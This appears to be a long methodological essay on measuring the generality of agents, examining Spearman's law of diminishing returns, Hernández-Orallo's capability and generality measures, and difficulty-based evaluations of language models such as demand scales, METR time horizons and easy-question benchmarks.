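Suppose a test has five items, with difficulties of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In a group with limits from 0 to 10, the items correlate at 0.40 on average. In a group with limits from 4 to 14, everyone passes the two easiest items, so they drop out of the calculation. The other three correlate at 0.50 on average. The abler group has the higher average correlation, although the test is easier for it.

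The law of diminishing returns can also appear in a population where everyone's curve is flat. In the earlier population, whose members each succeeded at random on 30%, 50% or 70% of items, tests of 100 items correlated at 0.92. With success rates of 85%, 90% and 95%, they correlate at only 0.65. Nobody in either population is general, so even if the law were well established, we could not infer from it whether individuals are general.

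### Capability against generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restated the law as a claim about individuals, that more capable agents should have lower γ. They calculated the correlation between capability and γ in each of their data sets.

| Data | Agents | Correlation of Ψ and γ |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 8 groups of primates or networks | 0.92 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.32 |
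| Odour span | 10 rats | 0.16 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.14 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | 0.13 |
| Iris flowers, by tree depth | 419 classifiers | 0.11 |
| Chess, Reykjavik | 12 programs | 0.09 |
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.03 |
| Video game competition | 23 programs | 0.02 |
| Atari, human reference score | 23 programs, 1 human | −0.01 |
| Atari, ranks | 23 programs, 1 human | −0.17 |
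| Iris flowers, by neighbours | 419 classifiers | −0.32 |

(The table leaves out the Leiden chess championship because of the probable copying error.)

Most of the values are close to zero, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the law. But several rows have too little data to tell. With ten rats, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.7. The mazes are more informative, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, but each person's γ is so noisy with 23 items that a real relationship would look weaker than it is. Among the 48 people who did the letter series, the correlation was 0.36, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.6. This is the best evidence in the table that more capable people may be more general, but it comes from one small sample.

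The 0.92 correlation deserves little weight, because the object-recognition test covers such a narrow range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise this problem when they present the figure. In their discussion they attribute the correlation to pressure on resources, but the narrow range is the right explanation.

The two iris rows use the same classifiers and flowers but different measures of difficulty, and their correlations have opposite signs. With 419 classifiers, neither correlation is likely to be a sampling fluke, at least if we treat the classifiers as independent. So whether this version of the law holds can depend on the scale used for difficulty. Even a change of unit can be enough to reverse a result, as with the two maze-running rats whose order reversed when difficulty was measured by area instead of width.

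Normalisation can also create a correlation between generality and capability. Suppose five agents have capabilities of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a scale that ends at 10, and their curves all have the same shape, with a spread of 0.5. Γ is 2 for all of them. But the same spread lowers γ more near the end of the scale, so γ falls from 0.99 for the weakest agent to 0.97 for the strongest, and its correlation with capability is −0.87. If the capabilities were 1 to 5 instead, the correlation would be +0.87, so the sign in this example depends only on which half of the scale the agents occupy.

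This restatement differs from Spearman's claim. He compared groups, and a group's correlations depend on how much its members differ in capability as well as on how uneven each member is. Spearman's pattern can appear when generality is unrelated to capability, as Jensen's objection shows, and can fail to appear when abler people really are less general. For example, if the less able group has an average spread of 2.89 and capabilities with a standard deviation of 5, its tests correlate at 0.75. An abler group with a spread of 4 and a standard deviation of 7 has the same correlation, even though its members are much more uneven. The correlations in the table therefore bear on a different question, arguably a more interesting one, and can't refute Spearman.

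### Game-playing programs and one-line worlds

Hernández-Orallo's 2019 paper follows Spearman's method more closely. It divides populations of programs by ability and compares the correlations between tasks across the resulting groups. The first population is the 23 entrants in the 2015 video game competition, with each of the 245 levels as a task. The correlation between levels averaged 0.106, and 58% of the 29,890 pairs correlated positively, which is a very weak positive manifold for a contest meant to reward general players.

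He then sorted the programs by average score and recalculated the correlation in overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest, but found no clear trend. To check whether matching difficulty to ability mattered, he first used the level numbers as a measure of difficulty, but these had almost no relation to how often programs won (a correlation of −0.03). He then measured difficulty by the share of attempts that the programs lost, and tested stronger groups on harder levels. The correlations rose slightly with ability, but the rise was significant for only two of the six group sizes. The five best programs had an average correlation of about 0.13 on the 53 hardest levels.

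For the second population, Hernández-Orallo wanted agents that nobody had designed, so he used 400 random programs of up to 20 instructions. He had tried an early version of the experiment by 2016. The world is a ring of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Each of the 256 possible rules is a task. An agent sits on one cell, sees the two neighbouring cells, and can move and change the cell it is on. It earns more reward when there are more 1s around it, and nearer cells count for more.

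The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, and about nine in ten pairs correlated positively. A program that keeps writing 1s does well under most rules and one that keeps writing 0s does badly, which explains this more simply than a faint general factor among random programs would. Hernández-Orallo therefore reversed the reward in half of the trials, so that agents sometimes had to surround themselves with 0s, and let agents see whether their last reward had been high. With 256 new random programs, the average correlation dropped to 0.004.

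One trick that works on every task can produce a positive manifold, so correlations between tasks can't distinguish such a trick from a broad ability.

The law of diminishing returns didn't reliably appear in this world either. In the first version, correlations fell slightly with ability for some group sizes, but they were lowest in the middle of the range and higher at both ends. In the second version, which gave harder tasks to more able programs, correlations rose very slightly with ability. Hernández-Orallo suggests the opposite hypothesis, a "universal law of augmenting returns", under which correlations grow with ability as long as the tasks are hard enough for the agents. He admits that his data can't establish it. The programs are so weak that they may have had no general ability to saturate.

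He also checked Jensen's objection by plotting the variance of the programs' average scores beside the correlations. The two plots look much alike, and he takes this as a sign that variance explains most of the pattern. But for a whole population the likeness is built in. He had rescaled every task to have a variance of one. With N tasks and an average correlation of r, the variance of the average scores must then be

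(1 + (N − 1) × r) / N.

This gives 0.110 for the games and 0.128 for the first cellular world, exactly the values he reports. The relationship is looser within smaller groups, but the two plots still show largely the same quantity, so one can't be used to explain the other.

### One factor in language models

Unlike earlier AI systems, language models form a large population that takes the same tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They prefer to call it "artificial general achievement", because it resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes and builds on these results.

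Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores are missing. Only 22 models had results on all four benchmarks in his main comparison: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). He divided these 22 models by release date.

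| Release date | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Later models are generally more capable, so this looks like Spearman's law in machines. Krakauer attributes it to changes in how developers built the models. In 2023 every company was training larger models in much the same way, and all abilities rose together. Developers then began to specialise, building some models to reason at length before answering and tuning others for code.

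The 64% is no evidence for this, because it comes from only four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain at least 50% of the variance on average. Even with eight models, the first component in Krakauer's shuffled data exceeded 61% one time in twenty. He says four models are too few for a significance test and treats the result as descriptive.

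The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. When GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is added, the figure falls from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer's tests show that a first component exists in both periods, but not whether it shrank. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 would be far from statistically significant in samples of this size.

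He argues that the decline is real because models within each period appeared only months apart, so general progress can't have inflated their correlations. But the period with the peak lasted thirteen months, about twice as long as the next one, at a time of rapid progress. The mix of old, weak models and new, strong ones could therefore have inflated its correlations more.

Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and Krakauer notes that a benchmark stops separating models once they approach its maximum score. Fogarty and Stankov made the same complaint about intelligence tests. According to the formula for correlations between tests, the average correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 if the later models' capabilities had a standard deviation about 45% smaller and each model were as uneven across tests as before.

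If we keep all 22 models together, the fall almost disappears. Krakauer added them one at a time in order of release, and the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout, ending at 93%. Some of that reflects progress, since newer models beat older ones at everything. After he removed the average improvement over time, the first component still explained 81%. With GPQA Diamond included, it explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, from 0.47 to 0.90. The paper's most solid result is that a model that is good for its date on one of these benchmarks is usually good for its date on the others.

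Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and correlates the remainders. Competition mathematics then correlates with science questions (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), while most other pairs correlate negatively. He concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The negative correlations are weak support for that, because the subtraction creates them. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remainders must add up to almost zero, and if one is positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks and no trade-offs, the correlations would average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average −0.24. The grouping into two pairs may still be real, although the link between competition mathematics and science had mostly disappeared by mid-2024.

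The size of the factor depends heavily on which models one includes. In a set of strong models whose capabilities have a standard deviation equal to their average spread, four tests that each cover one subject would correlate at 0.5, and the first component would account for 62.5% of the variance. Suppose an equal number of weaker models is added, differing among themselves just as much but with capabilities lower by four times that spread. The correlation would rise to 0.83 and the first component's share to 87.5%, even though no model had become more general.

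## Language models measured on difficulty scales

Factor analyses such as Krakauer's describe a pool of language models. To describe a single model, an evaluator can plot its success against difficulty and score how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. Dhar and colleagues called for this in 2025, though with a modified formula for spread. The evaluations in the table below use difficulty or ease, but none calculates spread or generality.

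| Evaluation | Difficulty | Main result for each model | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | Levels from 0 to 5+ on 18 dimensions | Ability on each dimension | Fitted, not scored |
| Workplace profiles | Levels from 0 to 5, merged into 8 dimensions | Capability on each dimension | Fixed at one value for all models |
| Time horizons | Time a skilled person needs | Task length at 50% and 80% success | Can be worked out from the two lengths |
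| Word-replacement rules | Number of rules | Number of rules followed at 95% success | Part of a fitted law, not scored |
| Medical questions | Item response theory | Ability in 11 topics | Used to sort models' responses into two profiles |
| Elementary questions | All easy for people | Success on one try and on repeated tries | No curve |

A 2022 paper, *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, studied GPT-3 with prompts that people wrote for themselves and concluded that it was far from general-purpose when used that way. In 2024, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* on several families of models, including GPT and LLaMA. The models did better on questions that people find easy. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions had improved on harder questions, but even they had no range of easy questions on which they made no errors.

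### Eighteen demand scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built the most elaborate of these scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. (*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.) They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a person takes to read and answer it.

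Each dimension has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5+, where 0 means the question doesn't require the ability. For example, a story in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that Anne has moved it, may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities. The language model GPT-4o rated the questions. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

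The researchers also wanted a level to mean the same thing on every dimension. As a rule of thumb, a question is at level l if a random group of 10^l people would contain at least one who answers correctly, 95% of the time. (They define l as the highest such number, but a bigger group only makes a correct answer more likely, so it must be the lowest.) The rule implies these success rates:

| Level | Share of people who would succeed |
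|---|---|
| 0 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Less than 0.03% |

Each level up is meant to correspond to about a tenth as many people succeeding at the task. This makes the scale's unit interpretable, but the rule only guided the writing of the rubrics, and the levels are not measured success rates.

To draw a model's curve for one dimension, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that dimension. At level 3 for natural science, for example, they drop any question that requires level 4 logic. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped logistic curve. They add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight, so that the curve must eventually fall.

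A model's ability is the difficulty level at which its fitted curve passes 50%. LLaMA-3.1-405B answered 62% of 3,785 natural science questions correctly, and its ability on them is 4.3. If the level 5 questions were repeated 500 times, its average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The calculation doesn't use other models' results, so it gives the individual measurement that Hernández-Orallo, one of the study's senior researchers, had wanted since 2018.

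Zhou and colleagues also estimate the curve's slope, which they interpret as how well a dimension predicts success. They note that the curves are steep for attention and flatter for social science. They don't turn the slope into a score for the model.

Steepness still affects the ability score, because the study in practice calculates ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For a logistic curve with its midpoint at b and a steepness of a, that area is

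ln(1 + e^(ab)) / a.

With the midpoint at level 3, the area under the curve is 3.00 for a steepness of 2 and 3.40 for a steepness of 0.5. The flatter curve gets a higher ability score, even though both models succeed half the time at level 3. The area and the midpoint agree only if the model's success is close to 100% at level 0, and Zhou and colleagues say that weaker models often start much lower.

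Another reason not to read the slopes as generality is that questions that are harder on one dimension tend to be harder on the others too. A question at level 1 in natural science can't exceed level 1 on any other dimension, but a question at level 5 can be anywhere up to level 5 on the others. A model that knew all of natural science but was weak at logic would therefore still have a falling curve for natural science.

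The battery also has few very easy questions. To avoid too many trivial items, the researchers chose benchmarks on which models roughly as capable as GPT-4 scored less than 75%, and no question has a demand of 0 on every dimension. This leaves out much of the difficulty range where gaps would appear in a capable but uneven model.

### How well the ratings predict

To predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model. Its inputs are the question's demand ratings and how guessable the question is, not the ability profiles. They measured accuracy by how often this predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

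| Predictor's input | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, through a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings do no better than a fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the levels capture something about difficulty that applies across benchmarks. However, the score fell more for some models than for others. Between the first column and the last, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of this to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models.

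### Profiles for workplace tasks

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues use similar ratings to judge which jobs suit an AI system. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate 19,535 benchmark questions. They merged 16 capabilities into eight, because questions that required one often required others, and estimated a capability profile for each of six systems from Google and OpenAI.

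They also asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work and divide 100 points among the capabilities each activity needs. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric average of its capabilities, weighted by those points. A geometric average limits how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The result can be used to rank systems and activities, but it is not a probability of doing the work successfully.

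Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failures matter more than a high score. Their ideal is a high jumper who clears every bar up to two metres and none above it, which is a perfect step with infinite generality. But their method can't identify a system like that. For a question that needs only one capability, it sets the probability of success at

1 / (1 + e^−(α + c − D)),

where D is the level of demand, c the system's capability and α a constant that all six systems share. The steepness is 1 for every system and every capability, so the spread is always 1.81 levels.

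They fix the slope because, they say, one system's results can't separate it from the scale of the capabilities and demands. This seems too pessimistic. The demand levels are fixed numbers, so the drop in success from one level to the next can be estimated from one system's answers, at least on questions that mostly need one capability. Zhou and colleagues routinely estimate it this way.

The profiles are also uneven across capabilities. Averaged over the six systems, capability ranges from 5.6 for semantic memory (memory for facts and meanings) down to 1.2 for instrumental reasoning and 0.3 for keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The eight averages have a standard deviation of 1.62 levels. If we treat the eight capabilities as members of a group, the earlier formula for a group's average curve gives a squared spread of 1.81² + 1.62², or an overall spread of 2.43 levels. Nearly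 half of the squared spread then comes from differences between capabilities. This is only an illustration, because the 1.81 is an assumption and Prunty and colleagues don't claim that a level means the same for different capabilities. If a scale did have that property, a profile could be turned into a single generality score in this way.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's 50% time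 horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon as the time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

METR published its newest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

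The 50% horizon measures capability, and the gap between the two horizons measures spread. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. If we count time in doublings, x = log₂(time), then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(a(x − x₅₀))),

where x₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives a(x₅₀ − x₈₀) = ln 4, so the steepness a is 1.386 divided by the gap in doublings. The spread of a logistic curve is 1.81/a. Putting the two together,

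S = 1.31 × log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

Only the ratio of the horizons matters. METR's figures for two models from 2025, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, give these results:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Spread in doublings | Γ per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.31 |

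GPT-5's spread of 3.2 doublings is large. If we interpret it as the standard deviation of the model's limits on different tasks, those limits typically differ from their average by a factor of about nine in human time. The difference between the two models' spreads is too small to mean much, since they would have been equal if GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 30 minutes instead of 25. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it regularised its fits. Regularisation penalises large coefficients and usually flattens a curve, so the correction could change these spreads.

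METR reports that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. If they double at the same rate, their ratio stays the same, and models become more capable without becoming more or less general on the logarithmic scale. In plain hours, however, their spread would double each time their horizons did. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the same ratio as GPT-5 would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

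The curve also implies that models are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. For GPT-5, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve is also unreliable at that level, because a logistic curve of this kind has to approach 100% as tasks get easier. If a model failed 3% of the simplest tasks for reasons unrelated to length, the curve could fit those failures only by becoming flatter.

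### What the horizons' spread contains

GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length vary partly by chance and partly because it consistently fails some of them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate is near 50%, so the variance of a single attempt is about 0.25. Results vary between attempts at the same task only in the mixed third, which accounts for at most a third of that variance. Differences between tasks would therefore account for at least two thirds. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a task with a 90% chance of success would still yield six successes in six runs 53% of the time.

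The spread in GPT-5's results near its horizon comes mostly from differences between tasks. Six runs per task are enough to show this, but the single attempts in most of the human and animal data are not.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. It would not change the spread, because all tasks share the error and the factor cancels when we divide one horizon by the other. If each task's time were instead off by a different random amount of that size, about 1.2 doublings, the errors would add roughly 1.2² to the squared spread. Removing them would reduce GPT-5's spread only from 3.2 to about 3.0.

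A bias that grows with task length would be harder to correct. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and the success curve would look too steep.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may not be an equal step in difficulty for a machine. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with human time. Difficulty for the machines hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

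This matters even more for spread than for capability. Suppose a system's success rate falls to 80% at 2 minutes and 50% at 30 minutes. Its spread would be 5.1 doublings, which looks extremely uneven, but the two points are almost in the same place on a scale of machine difficulty, where its curve could be close to a step. Comparing an early model whose horizon is in this flat stretch with a later model whose horizon is beyond it could easily show generality rising even if the models' consistency had not changed.

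The test also has to include tasks the agent can't do. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Faisal reports that the updated set includes much longer tasks. A fitted curve gives 80% and 50% horizons even when most of its descent lies beyond the longest task, but the ratio between them then depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

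### Counting instructions

Some tests of instruction following have a simpler scale. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and difficulty is the number of rules. This is close to the odour span task for rats, except that a program can generate as many trials as the researcher wants. From 642,430 trials, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini can apply 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. At the highest density of words to replace, the estimate falls to about 18 or 19 rules.

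Kutomanov's capacity is one point on the curve of success against difficulty, so it gives neither the area under the curve nor the spread. Adding a second threshold would show how steeply the curve falls, as it does with METR's horizons.

In IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. The 20 models tested showed three patterns of decline as the number of required words grew. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to some number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly, and GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout exponentially.

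The three shapes correspond to different levels of generality. Spread is zero for an ideal step and 0.58 times capability for a straight decline from 1 to 0. An exponential decline e^(−h/τ) has Ψ = τ and M = τ², so its squared spread is 2τ² − τ² = τ² and its spread equals its capability. If real curves followed these ideal shapes, the reasoning models would be the most general for their capability. This is the most direct sign of a difference in generality between language models in any of these evaluations, but it applies to one narrow kind of task. The curves are also incomplete, because the test ends at 500 instructions, where the best models still followed 68% of them.

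### Failures at easy tasks

Some models' accuracy hardly depends on difficulty. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 language models 1,100 medical questions in 11 topics and used item response theory to estimate each question's difficulty. They found two response profiles, one in which accuracy falls as questions get harder and one in which it doesn't. The second corresponds to a flat curve, with a γ of about 0.

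A flat curve can simply reflect how models format their answers. The models had to reply with a single letter, and any other reply counted as wrong, so a model that could answer the medical questions but often broke this rule would fail easy and hard ones alike. Average accuracy can't distinguish gaps in knowledge from sensitivity to a question's format. Luo and colleagues want to separate the two, and say that they need different remedies.

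Their difficulty estimates come from the results of the same 71 models, so the group's success rate falls with difficulty partly by construction, which makes a flat curve more notable. They also removed 455 of the 1,100 questions because results on them correlated too weakly with results on the rest of the topic. The removed questions include any that better models tended to get wrong, and a lack of generality would be easiest to see in those.

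*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested only the easy end of the difficulty scale. Its 544 questions include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture and listing the colours of particular letters in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 out of 16. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the weakest model in the main comparison scored 18.6%.

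Small changes in a question's wording or picture seem to matter more in these failures than independent slips do. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. If it always failed 3% of the families and always passed the others, it would score 97%, but each of the five best models got at least one answer right in every family. A model would come close to the actual result if it always failed one question in each of 16 families and made no other errors, which would give it a single-try accuracy of 97% and a family score of 88%. The real pattern is probably a mixture, but independent slips alone don't explain it.

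Such failures have a surprisingly large effect on Γ. If a model succeeds at a constant rate c up to difficulty D and never beyond, the earlier formula for a constant curve gives

S = D × √(c(1 − c)).

If a model succeeds on 97% of tasks up to a difficulty limit D, its spread is 0.17 times D. Γ is then 1.2 for a limit of 5 and 0.6 for a limit of 10, whereas it would be infinite if the model made no errors below its limit. The same error rate therefore lowers Γ more for more capable models, because they make those errors over a longer stretch of the scale. Normalised generality is much less affected by these errors. If the scale ends at twice D, γ without the root is 0.97.

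Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the 3% is not an estimate of how often these models fail at easy tasks in general. They should make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which means that even new models have some of the same weaknesses as earlier ones.

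### Whose easy tasks?

Four people answered one question from each family in the exam, without calculators or other aids, and were right 90.8% of the time. This overstates how well people did, because the average was 80.3% before the researchers dropped families in which fewer than three of the four succeeded. On single tries, the best models did better than the average person at questions chosen for being easy for people and hard for machines. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants or repeat the questions, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

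The exam's easy end is still defined by what humans find easy, and this choice affects measured generality. Suppose a model can do every task up to difficulty 5 on a human scale, except for the tenth of tasks at each level that require reading a picture closely. By the formula above, its spread is 5 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 1.5 and its Γ is 0.67. If we instead ordered the tasks by how hard they are for models like this one, the picture tasks would move to the hard end, the curve would become a step and Γ would be infinite, even though the model's answers would be the same.

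Something like this seems to be happening in the exam. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, while 58% of the questions included a picture. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less with vision than with text. This looks more like a partly missing ability than carelessness across all subjects.

Machines also need not learn easy things before hard ones, the way people learn to add before they multiply. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on questions from a single level of difficulty and tested them on the others. Neither easy nor hard training questions improved results consistently across the whole range. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, and sometimes the models ended up worse than before training. The difficulty ratings came from other models' results, so learning hard questions didn't reliably help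 with easy ones even when difficulty was measured on models rather than people.

These are good reasons not to treat a low γ on a human scale as proof that a model's abilities are disorganised, but weaker reasons to give up the human scale. Someone deciding whether to give a model a task usually has only their own sense of how hard it is. If the model fails at tasks that look easy, that person will trust it when they shouldn't, even if the failures follow a clear order on some other scale. Difficulties estimated from past results don't help with a new question until someone finds a way to place it on the same scale.

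Zhou and colleagues' ratings are a promising compromise, because they apply to new questions and predict success better than chance even on unfamiliar benchmarks. One could check them with a comparison like Fithian's of human time and machine difficulty, by estimating how hard the questions at each level of each dimension are for a range of models. If difficulty rises steadily from level to level, the human ordering also works for machines, and an uneven success curve is evidence about the model. If difficulty stays flat or falls between some levels, failures there are at least partly due to the scale. Fithian's comparison comes close to this for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.
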